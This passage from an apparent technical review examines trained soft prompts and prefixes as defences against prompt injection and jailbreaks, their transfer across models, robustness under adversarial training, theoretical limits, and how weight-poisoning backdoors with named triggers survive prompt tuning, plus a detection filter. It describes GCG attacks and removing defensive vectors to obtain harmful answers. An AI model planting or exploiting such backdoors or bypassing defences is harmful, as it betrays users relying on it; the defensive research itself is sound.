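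Even when the dimensions match, soft prompts trained on one model usually work poorly on another. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) tested prompts that make a model complete factual statements, and found that soft prompts "generalize extremely poorly" between models. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token would make the prompt portable, but on BERT-base this cut accuracy from 48.3% to 1.2% even without changing the model. Prompts built from real tokens from the start did better. One set, found by an automatic search on BERT-base, scored 50.1% on that model and between 29% and 32% on three others. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) still assumes that soft prompts do not normally transfer, and *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024) observes that people discard them when a newer model comes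 out.

Researchers have tried to avoid this waste by converting old prompts. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) projected prompts from one model into the embedding space of another. It also started new training from old prompts, which made training much faster and improved the results. *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (2022) covers the more common case, an update to the same model. Its conversion needs only the embedding tables of the old and new versions, with no training data for the task.

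One could, for example, fit a matrix that maps each word's old embedding to its new one and apply it to the prompt. This might suit DRO's vectors, which stay close to real words. DefensiveToken's vectors start from random values and end up far from any word, so a matrix fitted to words may not be accurate for them.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for detecting objects in images on Qwen3-VL-8B and loaded them unchanged into Qwen3.5-9B. The original model also produced a written version of each prompt by describing its vectors in words. In the new model, the vectors outperformed the written versions on 18 of 20 datasets, by an average of 2.3 points of detection accuracy. Some of what a prompt has learned can therefore carry over when a model is updated to a related one. But the written version is a weak baseline, and a prompt retrained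 for the new model could be much better than both.

These experiments all cover ordinary tasks. A prompt that loses a little accuracy at detecting objects is still useful, but a defence that weakens a little may let an attacker through, and nobody will notice the change in normal use. An operator should therefore treat a prompt carried over from an older model as an untested defence. Retraining is safer and takes only about an hour on four graphics processors for DefensiveToken.

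Like trained prompts, LoRA and adapter weights are fitted to one particular model, so switching models means training them again, as it does with full fine-tuning. Only a written prompt can be reused on a new model without retraining, and it still needs testing there.

### Leaving the defence out

Removing a trained prompt restores the original model exactly, because the model's own weights never change. Any loss of usefulness, such as Penman found with DefensiveToken, is therefore limited to requests that carry the vectors. But this also makes it easier to leave the protection out by mistake. If a programmer forgets the five vectors in one part of an application, the model still answers normally there, and nothing indicates that the protection is missing. vLLM can similarly leave out a LoRA. Operators can set it to apply a particular LoRA automatically when a request includes, for example,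 audio or images, but if a request includes both and each has its own LoRA, vLLM applies neither.

Whether removal is a weakness depends on who benefits from the defence. Prompt injection threatens the person running the model, who therefore has good reason to keep the vectors in place. To defend against jailbreaks, a company that runs the model on its own servers can add the vectors to every request, and users can't remove them. Once the weights are public, however, anyone who wants harmful answers can run the model without the vectors.

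An unmerged LoRA is as easy to leave out as a trained prompt. A developer who wants the defence to stay with published weights would have to merge the LoRA or fine-tune the whole model, and never release the original weights. A user could still try to train the defence away, but that takes more effort than leaving out five vectors.

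## Whether training fewer weights makes a model more or less robust

Some comparisons find that a model is harder to attack when training changes fewer of its weights, and others find the opposite. Much depends on how robust the pretrained model already is. Freezing most of a robust model's weights helps preserve that robustness, but if the pretrained model is fragile, the small trained part has to supply the whole defence.

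### Two opposed expectations

Freezing the pretrained weights could make a model more robust. Pretraining on a large dataset gives the model features that remain reliable across many inputs, and training the weights further on a small dataset can replace those features with shortcuts that an attacker can exploit.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, try to put this into a formula. Their classifier adds up d weak features, each only slightly correlated with the right label, and fine-tuning changes k of its weights. To reach 99% accuracy, the strength η of each feature must satisfy

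η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d)

With d = 10,000, the formula gives a threshold of 0.023 when k is tiny and 0.016 for full fine-tuning, where k = d. A fully fine-tuned classifier can therefore rely on weaker features, which an attacker can reverse with smaller changes. But the formula is right only if the k changed weights bring in k new features. In the paper's set-up, the changed weights act on features the classifier already uses, so full fine-tuning doubles every weight, which changes no predictions. Training more weights may still make a model less robust, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

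The other expectation is that a model can't learn a defence when only a few weights are trained. *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that full fine-tuning can reach any model that a restricted method can reach, so its best possible result is at least as good. This holds for LoRA, which merges into the weights, but the argument doesn't directly cover prefixes, which can't be merged this way. It also concerns the best model that full fine-tuning could reach, which training may not find.

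Their analysis of training data has room for both expectations. It treats the error after training as roughly

A + √(p/N)

where p is the number of trained weights, N the number of training examples and A the error of the best model within reach. Training more weights lowers A but raises the second term, which represents overfitting. A small trained part should therefore do best when data are scarce or when the frozen model is already close to what is needed. The formula is only a rough guide. For eight billion weights and 50,000 examples, the second term is 400, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

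### After ordinary training

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa in the ordinary way, with no defence, and tested it on AdvGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests with texts altered in advance to fool models. These are their average accuracies on the altered texts, in percent:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Prefix | LoRA | Bias terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 36.6 | 34.7 | 30.9 | 28.2 |
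| RoBERTa-large | 55.4 | 55.3 | 54.0 | 52.0 |

They conclude that full fine-tuning is more robust, but their results only weakly support this for prefixes. On RoBERTa-base, the prefix scored higher than full fine-tuning on three of the six tests, including sentiment (43.9% against 34.6%), and lower on the three that ask whether one sentence follows from another. On RoBERTa-large, it scored higher on five of the six. The paper gives full fine-tuning an average of 55.4% on those six tests, but the individual scores average 53.8%, which would put the prefix 1.5 points ahead. Most of the scores varied by one to three points between runs, so the fairest reading is that the two methods tied.

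A model trained with LoRA can score lower than a fully fine-tuned one on misleading passages without being more fragile. When answering questions about the original passages, RoBERTa-base had an F1 score of 89.9 with full fine-tuning and 87.0 with LoRA. With misleading sentences added to the passages, the scores were 79.2 and 77.3. LoRA's score therefore fell slightly less, by 9.7 points compared with 10.7 for full fine-tuning.

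Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for images, with 231 fine-tuned vision transformers and seven methods, none of which used prompts or prefixes. They attacked the models at intervals during training, using PGD with a budget of 1/255. On Caltech256, a set of photographs of objects, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to about 90%. The ranking of two methods could easily depend on when researchers stop training.

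To allow for this, Li and colleagues plotted the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy that each method reached at any time, and measured the area under the curve. Higher is better:

| Trained part | CIFAR-10 | Caltech256 | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias terms only | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Compacter (a compressed adapter) | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary adapter | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
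| Whole model | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Final classifier only | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The methods' robustness ranking doesn't follow the number of weights they train. Training only the classifier changes the fewest weights and did poorly on all three datasets, while full fine-tuning, which changes all of them, beat both LoRA and the ordinary adapter on Caltech256.

### Choosing which weights to train

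None of those models had learned a defence. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, compared methods under adversarial training. Their own method, SAFT, first makes one adversarial pass over the training data and adds up the size of each weight's gradient. It then trains only the attention and feed-forward weights with the largest totals and leaves the rest at their pretrained values. These are the clean and robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255:

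| Model | Full fine-tuning | SAFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0 / 41.2 | 82.6 / 41.6 | 79.5 / 38.6 |
| ViT-S | 83.1 / 40.5 | 78.1 / 38.5 | 75.6 / 35.0 |
| Swin-B | 72.0 / 35.9 | 67.4 / 33.2 | 67.3 / 29.9 |

On ViT-B, SAFT trained 3.6% of the weights and slightly beat full fine-tuning under all four attacks in the study. On the other two models it fell behind by 1.1 to 2.7 points, depending on the attack, though Wang and colleagues describe the gap as about 1%. SAFT also lost 2.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy. The ViT-B result also depends on the training objective. With MART, full fine-tuning reached 44.7% under AutoAttack and SAFT reached 40.5%.

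Their most informative experiment varied which weights were trained while keeping their number fixed. Training a random 5% of the candidate weights gave 11.9% robust accuracy under PGD. Choosing the 5% with the largest gradients on clean images gave 25.4%, and using gradients on attacked images instead gave 44.4%. Even 1% of the weights, chosen by gradients on attacked images, gave 43.7%. Training a small set of weights can evidently produce a defence if the weights are well chosen.

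*I-GUARD*, by Mamta and Cocarascu, applies a similar idea to text classifiers. It looks for the weights most responsible for errors under attack and fine-tunes only those.

*Elytra* (2025) reports that adversarial training of a ViT-B on street images worked better the fewer weights were frozen. Yet a LoRA of rank 16 kept the model's robustness with 99.7% fewer trained weights than a version with three frozen layers. Freezing whole layers is a crude way to train fewer weights because those layers can't change at all, whereas LoRA can make small changes in many places. The comparison used only one attack, so it doesn't show how well the protection extends to others.

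### Starting from a robust model

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, ran the comparison most relevant to prefixes, because one of their six methods used deep prompts. They used adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 for every method, and always attacked the model with its trained prompts or adapters in place.

Full fine-tuning always outperformed methods that train fewer weights when starting from an ordinary pretrained model. On Caltech256, none of those methods reached 20% robust accuracy. Starting from CLIP, which was pretrained on far more data, didn't help. The gap that Eskandar and colleagues found between prompts and full fine-tuning fits this pattern.

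The order changed when Hua and colleagues started from a model that had already had adversarial training on ImageNet. These are the clean and robust accuracies under PGD, in percent, averaged over CIFAR-10 and Caltech256:

| Trained part | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 80.2 / 44.2 | 85.2 / 54.1 |
| Deep prompts | 82.1 / 50.5 | 85.0 / 55.2 |
| LoRA | 82.6 / 50.7 | 83.5 / 53.6 |
| Adapters | 83.1 / 49.6 | 85.2 / 54.2 |
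| Final classifier only | 81.9 / 42.0 | 83.0 / 45.9 |

With ViT-B, deep prompts beat full fine-tuning by more than six points. With Swin-B, the difference was about one point.

To measure how much robustness each method kept from pretraining, Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned the robust model on clean images only. Training just the classifier preserved at least 20 points more robustness on Caltech256 than any other method, so freezing does protect pretrained features. Adversarial fine-tuning supplied only 13% of the final robustness when just the classifier was trained, compared with 78% for deep prompts.

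Full fine-tuning also had a disadvantage unrelated to the number of weights trained. Every method added a classifier with random starting values, and in full fine-tuning that classifier's errors can disturb the whole network. When Hua and colleagues first trained the classifier alone, using adversarial training, full fine-tuning then gave the best results in their study, averaged over five datasets.

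### Editing hidden states

A representation edit is a small trained function that changes hidden states directly, whereas a prefix can influence them only through attention. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, use the edit

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R picks out r directions in the hidden state h, and the edit replaces the part of h along those directions with the trained values Wh + b. For Llama 3.1 8B with r = 64, the edit has about 524,000 trained numbers, slightly fewer than a prefix of ten positions has.

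They trained the edit with latent adversarial training, in which the inner search shifts hidden states instead of looking for actual words. The task was to classify film reviews while an attacker used GCG to add ten tokens at the end. These are the attack success rates over 100 reviews, in percent:

| Model | No defence | All weights trained | LoRA | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
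| Qwen2.5 3B | 99 | 10 | 35 | 26 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 97 | 14 | 19 | 33 |

Training all the weights was the most robust choice here, but the edit was more robust on two other tasks with Pythia. On spam detection, attacks succeeded 8% of the time with the edit, compared with 29% when all the weights were trained. On checking passwords, the rates were 52% and 88%.

The number of trained weights can't account for the whole gap on film reviews either. To save computation, He and colleagues generated the training attacks on a pruned copy of the model. Without that shortcut, attack success on Pythia would have been 26%, not 33%. Applying the edit to the last 20 tokens instead of only the last one made a larger difference, cutting attack success from 61% to 26% without adding any trained weights.

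The evaluation attack accounted for the edit, which makes these figures more credible than those from a static test. However, the edits started from classifiers already fully fine-tuned on each task. The experiment therefore shows that a small edit can add robustness to an adapted model, but does not test whether it can teach a frozen pretrained model both the task and the defence.

### Very small training sets

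Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, report the most favourable result for training fewer weights. They trained DeBERTa-v3, a language model, to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories from a small set of examples, using adversarial training in which the attack shifts the word embeddings in a single step. Compared with training without the attack, accuracy averaged over clean questions and questions with words replaced, deleted or swapped rose by 19.6 points with LoRA, 12.8 with bias terms only and 9.7 with adapters, but only 0.9 with full fine-tuning. The study did not test prefixes.

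These are gains over ordinary training, so they don't show which method was most accurate. LoRA also gained more on clean questions (23.6 points) than on altered ones (17.1 to 18.8), so the gap in accuracy between them grew. Adversarial training seems mainly to have helped LoRA learn the task from very few examples. In a related test with BERT, its benefit to LoRA on clean questions shrank from 7 points with 5% of the training data to 0.2 points with all of it. The alterations were also random, so the result is weak evidence of how LoRA would perform against an attacker who searches for the worst one.

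### The effect of the prompt format

Comparisons involving prompts can mix up two changes: freezing the model, and having it answer in words instead of through a new classifier. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) made only the second change in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*. They added a template such as "This movie is" followed by a blank, and trained every weight of RoBERTa-base to fill the blank with a word that stood for the label.

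Under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, accuracy on BoolQ was 28.2% with a new classifier and 42.9% with templates. On AG News, it was 42.9% with a new classifier and 51.5% with templates. Accuracy on unattacked text hardly differed. The models had no frozen weights or trained vectors, so neither freezing nor trained vectors can explain the gain.

Part of the gain came from averaging the answers over four templates, since a single template reached only 35.9% on BoolQ. When Raman and colleagues kept the classifier but removed its largest layer of random starting weights, accuracy under attack was 37.4%. On this dataset, using one template helped no more than having fewer random weights. Hua and colleagues later found that random starting weights also handicap image models. The template format needed pretraining to be useful. In a RoBERTa with random weights throughout,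 it scored 11.7%, compared with 14.8% for the classifier.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because current chat models already answer in words and need no new classifier. They still matter for reading older research, where a frozen model may answer in words while the fully fine-tuned model uses a new classifier. Readers could then mistake a benefit of the answer format for a benefit of freezing.

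### Unequal tuning and unequal attacks

Methods also differ in how carefully researchers tune them. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. Some earlier reports that methods that train few weights matched full fine-tuning were based on scores from the same data used to choose the best model. In a comparison with separate data for each purpose and 10 to 20 runs per method, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

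That evidence concerns clean accuracy, but robustness studies can have the same fault. Wang and colleagues report one starting learning rate for all their training. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, LoRA's robust accuracy fell to 4.9%, compared with 14.9% for full fine-tuning and 14.3% for SAFT. They attribute this to LoRA's low rank, but an unsuitable learning rate could have contributed. Prefixes are at least as exposed to this problem because they depend so much on the learning rate and starting values.

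The strength of the attack can also change the ranking. Li and colleagues could compare undefended image models because their attack budget was only 1/255. At 8/255, the undefended models in Wang and colleagues' tests scored zero, so a method's advantage under the weak attack may disappear under the stronger one.

For text, training on shifted embeddings is a poor substitute for training on some real changes. In one of Cohen and colleagues' tests, which deleted a character, LoRA's accuracy was 60.7% after ordinary training, 60.8% after training on shifted embeddings, and 65.1% after training that included actual character edits. A small trained part may therefore appear to lack capacity when its training did not cover the attack. Some text attacks also change the meaning. In Raman and colleagues' study, graduate students labelled 85% of the original texts correctly but only 74% of the altered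 ones.

### Where this leaves prefixes

Li, Wang, Cohen, He and their colleagues tested no prefixes, so their results for LoRA, adapters, sparse updates and edits apply to prefixes only by analogy. There is less direct evidence on trained prompts and prefixes. After ordinary training, a model with a prefix resisted altered text about as well as a fully fine-tuned one. Adversarial training helped a prefix less than a full model in Yang and Liu's experiment, and against prompt injection, StruQ with full fine-tuning withstood GCG better than DefensiveToken's five embeddings did. Deep prompts matched or beat full fine-tuning only in image models that were already robust, and even there full fine-tuning did better again with a better starting classifier.

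None of these studies gives a language model's prefix the same advantage by starting from an adversarially pretrained model. A fair test would start from such a model and train a prefix, a LoRA and the full model, using the same output format for all three and tuning the learning rate separately for each. It would then attack each finished system directly.

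## What prompts cannot change in a frozen model

When a prefix performs badly in an experiment, the cause may be a limit on what prefixes can do or just a poor learning rate. Mathematical results can distinguish the two, at least for simplified models. Some show that no prompt can produce a certain behaviour, while others show that a prompt can produce almost any behaviour. Most of these results are compatible because their assumptions about the frozen model differ.

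### Attention ratios within one layer

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) compares prefixes with full fine-tuning inside a single attention layer. The score between two tokens depends on a matrix H, the product of the layer's query and key matrices. Full fine-tuning can change H, and so raise one token's score while lowering another's. A prefix does not change H and shrinks the attention weights of all content tokens by the same factor. If a token attends mostly to one word, no prefix in that layer can make it attend more to another word than to that one.

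The proof assumes that the hidden states entering the layer stay the same. This always holds in the first layer, and when Petrov and colleagues added a prefix to the first layer of LLaMA, the relative attention there did not change. The assumption generally fails in higher layers when a lower layer has a prefix.

A transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained from scratch, learned to sort ten digits into ascending order, with 91% of sequences fully correct. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix of one vector scored 0%. With the prefix, the model still attended to the smallest digits first, as it had before.

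Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. A one-layer model with four heads learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number, and adding two to each number. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so without a prefix the model did one at random. With a prefix trained for one task, it did that task correctly 90% to 98% of the time. In a 40-layer model with the same pretraining, a prefix of ten vectors got the model to combine two tasks in a new way, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a ten-vector prefix reached only 1% accuracy on a counting task, which replaces each number with how often it occurs, so that 3, 5, 3 becomes 2, 1, 2.

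LoRA reached 92% accuracy on the counting task in a four-layer model, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%. Petrov and colleagues explain that the task requires new attention patterns. But they applied LoRA only to the feed-forward networks, so H stayed the same in every layer. LoRA could change attention only by changing the hidden states that later layers receive, and a prefix can do that too. The fixed ratios within a layer therefore can't fully explain the prefix's failure. Either the prefix had too little influence on later layers or its training went wrong.

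### The effect on the next layer

Suppose every token gives a share a of its first-layer attention to one prefix vector with value m. The output for token i changes from tᵢ to (1 − a)tᵢ + am. If we ignore everything between the two attention layers, including the feed-forward network, the second layer's score between tokens i and j becomes

(1 − a)² tᵢᵀHtⱼ + a(1 − a) mᵀHtⱼ + terms that do not depend on j

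The last terms cancel in the softmax. The first term is the original score, scaled down. The second term is new and can change which tokens get the most attention. If two tokens originally score 1 and 0, the first token gets 2.72 times as much attention as the second. If a = 0.5 and mᵀHtⱼ is 0 for the first token and 8 for the second, the new scores are 0.25 and 2, and the second token gets 5.8 times as much attention as the first.

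Full fine-tuning is still more flexible. The new term raises or lowers token j's attention score equally for every other token, whereas a change to H can depend on both tokens. In a real model, a differs between tokens and there are feed-forward networks between the attention layers, so the effect over many layers is much harder to calculate.

Haonan Wang and colleagues, who developed PrefixMemory-Tuning, presented the altered attention patterns described earlier as evidence against Petrov and colleagues' explanation. But they looked at the last layer, where prefixes in lower layers had already changed the inputs, so their measurements don't contradict the proof. Their evidence is also limited to attention maps for one example from each of two datasets, and similarity scores for hidden states, which reflect attention only indirectly.

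The two groups disagree about why prefixes often perform poorly. Petrov and colleagues blame the limited ways a prefix can affect the model, while Wang and colleagues blame the competition between prefix and input in the softmax. Neither group's experiments rule out the other's explanation.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a stricter limit for a one-layer transformer by constructing a dataset of two examples that no prompt of any length can fit.

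Each input has two tokens, and the second token, x₀, is the same in both. The desired outputs at x₀ differ. Let o₁ and o₂ be the attention outputs at x₀ without a prompt. With a prompt they become

(1 − a₁)o₁ + a₁m and (1 − a₂)o₂ + a₂m

The shares a₁ and a₂ can differ because the prompt competes with a different first token in each example. But m must be the same in both, since it depends only on the prompt and the query from x₀.

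The layer then adds x₀ and applies the feed-forward network. Suppose this network never gives the same output for two different inputs. To produce the two desired answers, the attention outputs must then equal two particular vectors, r₁ and r₂. In four dimensions, the dataset's designer could arrange the following:

| | Without a prompt | Needed for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| First example | o₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | r₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) |
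| Second example | o₂ = (0, 0, 0, 1) | r₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0) |

In the first example, the third entry has to fall from 1 to 0. The prompt can only shrink the 1, not remove it, so the third entry of m must be negative to cancel the rest. In the second example, the third entry is already 0 and must stay 0, so the third entry of m must be 0. No m meets both conditions. A longer prompt offers more choices of m, but it still has to use the same m for both examples. The argument also applies to a prefix with separately trained keys and values.

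Changing the feed-forward network solves the problem easily, because its two input vectors differ and it can learn to map each to the right answer. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on three such datasets. Lengthening the prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while a small LoRA update to the feed-forward network reduced it almost to zero.

The shared token has a practical counterpart in Yang and Liu's classifier, where every review ends with the same answer marker. In the first layer, m is therefore the same at that position for every review. From the second layer up, the marker's hidden state carries information about the review, so its query differs between reviews and m can differ too. The proof therefore doesn't carry over to deeper models, an extension Wang and colleagues list as future work. The proof also concerns exact output vectors, whereas a classifier only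 needs its output to be on the correct side of a decision boundary.

One result applies to transformers with many layers. If every attention block and every feed-forward network brings its inputs closer together, two different inputs can never produce the same output, so no prompt can fit a dataset that requires them to. Large prompt vectors can break this condition, and in a test on LLaMA 7B the prompt vectors kept growing during training until the loss levelled off. That fits the theory, but it does not show that they grew because larger vectors avoid the limit.

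The comparison of parameter counts doesn't prove that LoRA needs fewer parameters than prompt tuning. For some datasets of n examples, a one-layer model needs at least n prompt vectors of d numbers each, or at least nd parameters. LoRA can manage with a number of parameters proportional to nd, so both figures grow at the same rate.

### Transformers that a prompt can control completely

The same paper proves that a suitably built transformer can imitate any function in a very broad class if it gets the right prompt. Wang and colleagues first round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. They then number these functions and build a transformer that reads a function's number from the prompt and computes that function. The count grows very fast, and one input number and one output number, each rounded to ten values, already allow 10¹⁰ functions.

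The universality proof is compatible with the two-example proof. The two-example proof starts with a given one-layer transformer and builds a dataset to defeat it, whereas the universality proof starts with the functions and builds a transformer to suit them. Petrov and colleagues also prove limits and construct a transformer of this kind, in which a single trained vector can specify any mapping from one input token to one output token. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 such mappings, and one real token could select at most three of them. The vector works as a lookup table, and Petrov and colleagues point out that ordinary pretrained models do not use their inputs this way.

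Later results use simpler constructions. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses short prompts and eight layers, but it replaces the usual activation function in the first layer with a special one. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), by Petrov, Torr and Bibi, resolves a question left open in their earlier paper by proving that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. For functions on whole sequences, the required depth grows in proportion to sequence length, according to the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025).

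Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, object that earlier universality results rely on particular weights, which training may never produce. They prove a similar result for a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights. Each vector in their prompt stores a sample point and the target function's value there. Vectors whose points are closer to the input receive more attention, so the output is an average of the stored values, weighted toward nearby points.

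Suppose the prompt stores the value 10 at point 0 and 20 at point 1. For an input of 0.25, the first point might get 73% of the attention and the second 27%, which gives an output of 12.7. More sample points make the estimate more accurate.

This result is compatible with the limits on one-layer models because the input is a single token, so there is no relative attention among content tokens for a prompt to change. A defence built this way would also need an impractical number of vectors for complicated inputs, since it would have to store an answer for every region of possible texts. For functions that change at a limited rate, halving the error bound takes about 2.8 times as many vectors when the inputs vary along one dimension, but about 2,000 times as many when they vary along 20.

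Prompts made of real words have stricter limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that no fixed transformer can solve every task with a written prompt of manageable length. When the prompt is much longer than the task, the model will probably give the same answer to every question that has the same length and last token. They also prove that finding the best written prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This gives a defender little protection, because an attacker needs only a string that works, and GCG usually found one on undefended models.

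### A prompt as evidence about the task

These proofs don't settle what a prompt can do to a model with ordinary pretraining. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) approaches that question through Bayesian statistics. Pretraining exposes a model to text from many sources, or tasks. To predict the next token well, the model has to infer the task from the text so far. An ideal model would assign a probability to each task, update these probabilities with every token and average the tasks' predictions, weighted by the probabilities. A prompt then serves as extra evidence for one task.

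The experiments use coin flips. In pretraining, every sequence comes from a new coin, whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After h heads and t tails, the ideal prediction for another head is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). Suppose the target coin lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt with one head and seven tails gives a prediction of exactly 0.2, but one more head moves it to 0.27. A prompt with 20 heads and 80 tails gives 0.206, and one more head moves it only to 0.214. A long enough prompt can therefore make the model predict as if the coin's probability of heads were known.

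No prompt made of coin flips can prepare the ideal pretrained predictor for a different target task, where each sequence comes from one of two coins with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. After six heads and four tails, a predictor designed for this task assigns a probability of 0.94 to the 0.8 coin and 0.76 to heads on the next flip. The pretrained predictor assigns 0.58 to heads. Flips can move its estimate of the heads probability close to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, but they can't rule out every value except 0.2 and 0.8.

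A prompt also cannot adapt a frozen model to a task that differs substantially from everything in pretraining, because the ideal model assigns that task a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. In both cases, the weights may have to change.

Genewein and colleagues tested this on a transformer with one attention layer. On the single coin, a soft prompt of six vectors reached the best possible performance, but no sequence of six real flips did. On the two-coin target, a soft prompt improved performance but did not reach the optimum, even when lengthened to 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached it.

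Soft prompts can also do things the Bayesian account does not cover, because their vectors resemble nothing the model saw in pretraining. A soft prompt made a transformer with random weights predict coin flips almost optimally, although the model had no pretrained behaviour to select. The effect faded quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used for tuning. A prompt therefore seems mainly to select among the behaviours a pretrained model has learned, though it can have other effects.

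### Existing refusals and missing distinctions

If this account is right, a trained prompt should bring out a refusal the model has already learned more easily than it can teach the model a distinction it lacks. This is an inference, since none of these theoretical papers tested a defence.

Several earlier results support this. A single DefensiveToken stopped nearly all the fixed injections, though it was probably too small to teach the Llama models to recognise injections. Zheng and colleagues found that chat models already separate harmful from harmless questions without a safety prompt. In Hua and colleagues' image experiments, deep prompts did about as well as full fine-tuning when the frozen model was already robust, but not when it was fragile. Obidov and colleagues' single fixed vector also failed on models with weak safety training, though it had too few trained parameters for a fair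 test.

Other results fit less well. Eskandar and colleagues' deep prompts gave an ordinary, fragile image model some robustness it had not shown before, with all its original weights frozen. On Falcon3, one DefensiveToken did little, but five worked well against fixed attacks. The larger set may have taught the model something new, or the distinction may already have been there but took more than one token to bring out.

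That ambiguity makes the inference hard to test, because any result can be explained afterward by saying that the model had or lacked the skill. For a fair test, a researcher could first measure how well a simple classifier tells injected instructions from legitimate ones using the hidden states of a dozen frozen models, then predict from the scores which models a prompt will protect. Even a high score would show only that the information is present in the hidden states, and a prompt might still be unable to make the later layers use it.

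Petrov and colleagues argue that jailbreaks succeed because safety training hides a model's harmful abilities without removing them. A defensive prompt also leaves those abilities in the weights, so an attacker who overcomes the prompt's influence can still bring them out.

### Backdoors in the frozen weights

Freezing a model also preserves any flaw that someone planted in it. In a weight-poisoning backdoor, an attacker trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a secret trigger, then publishes the weights. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so users are unlikely to notice the backdoor. This differs from a universal trigger, which exploits a weakness that nobody intended.

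Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such a backdoor survives when the victim adapts the model to a task using clean data. They used three kinds of trigger: the rare word "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and a particular grammatical structure. The task was to classify the film reviews in SST-2. The attacker knew the task but not the victim's data, and planted the backdoor using other film reviews. These are the attack success rates after adaptation, in percent:

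| Model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Word | 77.6 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.3 |
| BERT | Sentence | 68.2 | 100 | 99.8 | 95.9 |
| BERT | Grammar | 67.9 | 79.3 | 91.3 | 80.8 |
| RoBERTa | Word | 13.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 43.8 |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 66.3 |
| RoBERTa | Grammar | 58.5 | 71.1 | 80.6 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA | Word | 33.7 | 100 | 100 | – |
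| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 100 | – |
| LLaMA | Grammar | 47.2 | 70.9 | 95.1 | – |

The backdoor survived prompt tuning almost intact in most cases. Clean data never contain the trigger, so training on them does not directly penalize the model's response to it. Full fine-tuning may still damage that response by accident because it changes the weights involved, whereas prompt tuning leaves them as the attacker set them. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed at about 89% or higher throughout, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

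P-tuning v2 weakened the backdoor considerably in RoBERTa. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because it trains more parameters than input-level prompt tuning does, but P-tuning v2 had much less effect in BERT. Full fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor either. When the attacker had planted it using the victim's own training data, the sentence trigger still worked 99.7% of the time in the fully fine-tuned LLaMA.

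All these prompts were trained for ordinary tasks, not as defences. A prompt trained on inputs with the trigger and the correct labels might suppress the backdoor, but the defender normally doesn't know the trigger. Adversarial training that searches for universal triggers might find it, since planted triggers are especially effective. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

Their own defence uses the backdoor's persistence to detect it. They train a second soft prompt for the suspect model on the same reviews, but with random labels. The prompt learns nothing useful from these labels, so on a clean review the model gives each label a probability of around 50%. When the trigger is present, the backdoor still works and the model gives one label a very high probability. The program therefore rejects any input where a label's probability exceeds 70% and passes the rest to the normal classifier.

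For classifiers adapted with prompt tuning, this filter cut the success rate of the word trigger from 100% to zero on RoBERTa and LLaMA, and from 98.8% to 7.8% on BERT. The grammatical trigger still succeeded 10.9% of the time on RoBERTa, 42.8% on BERT and 50.2% on LLaMA. The filter also rejected some clean reviews, which lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on RoBERTa and by up to six points on BERT.

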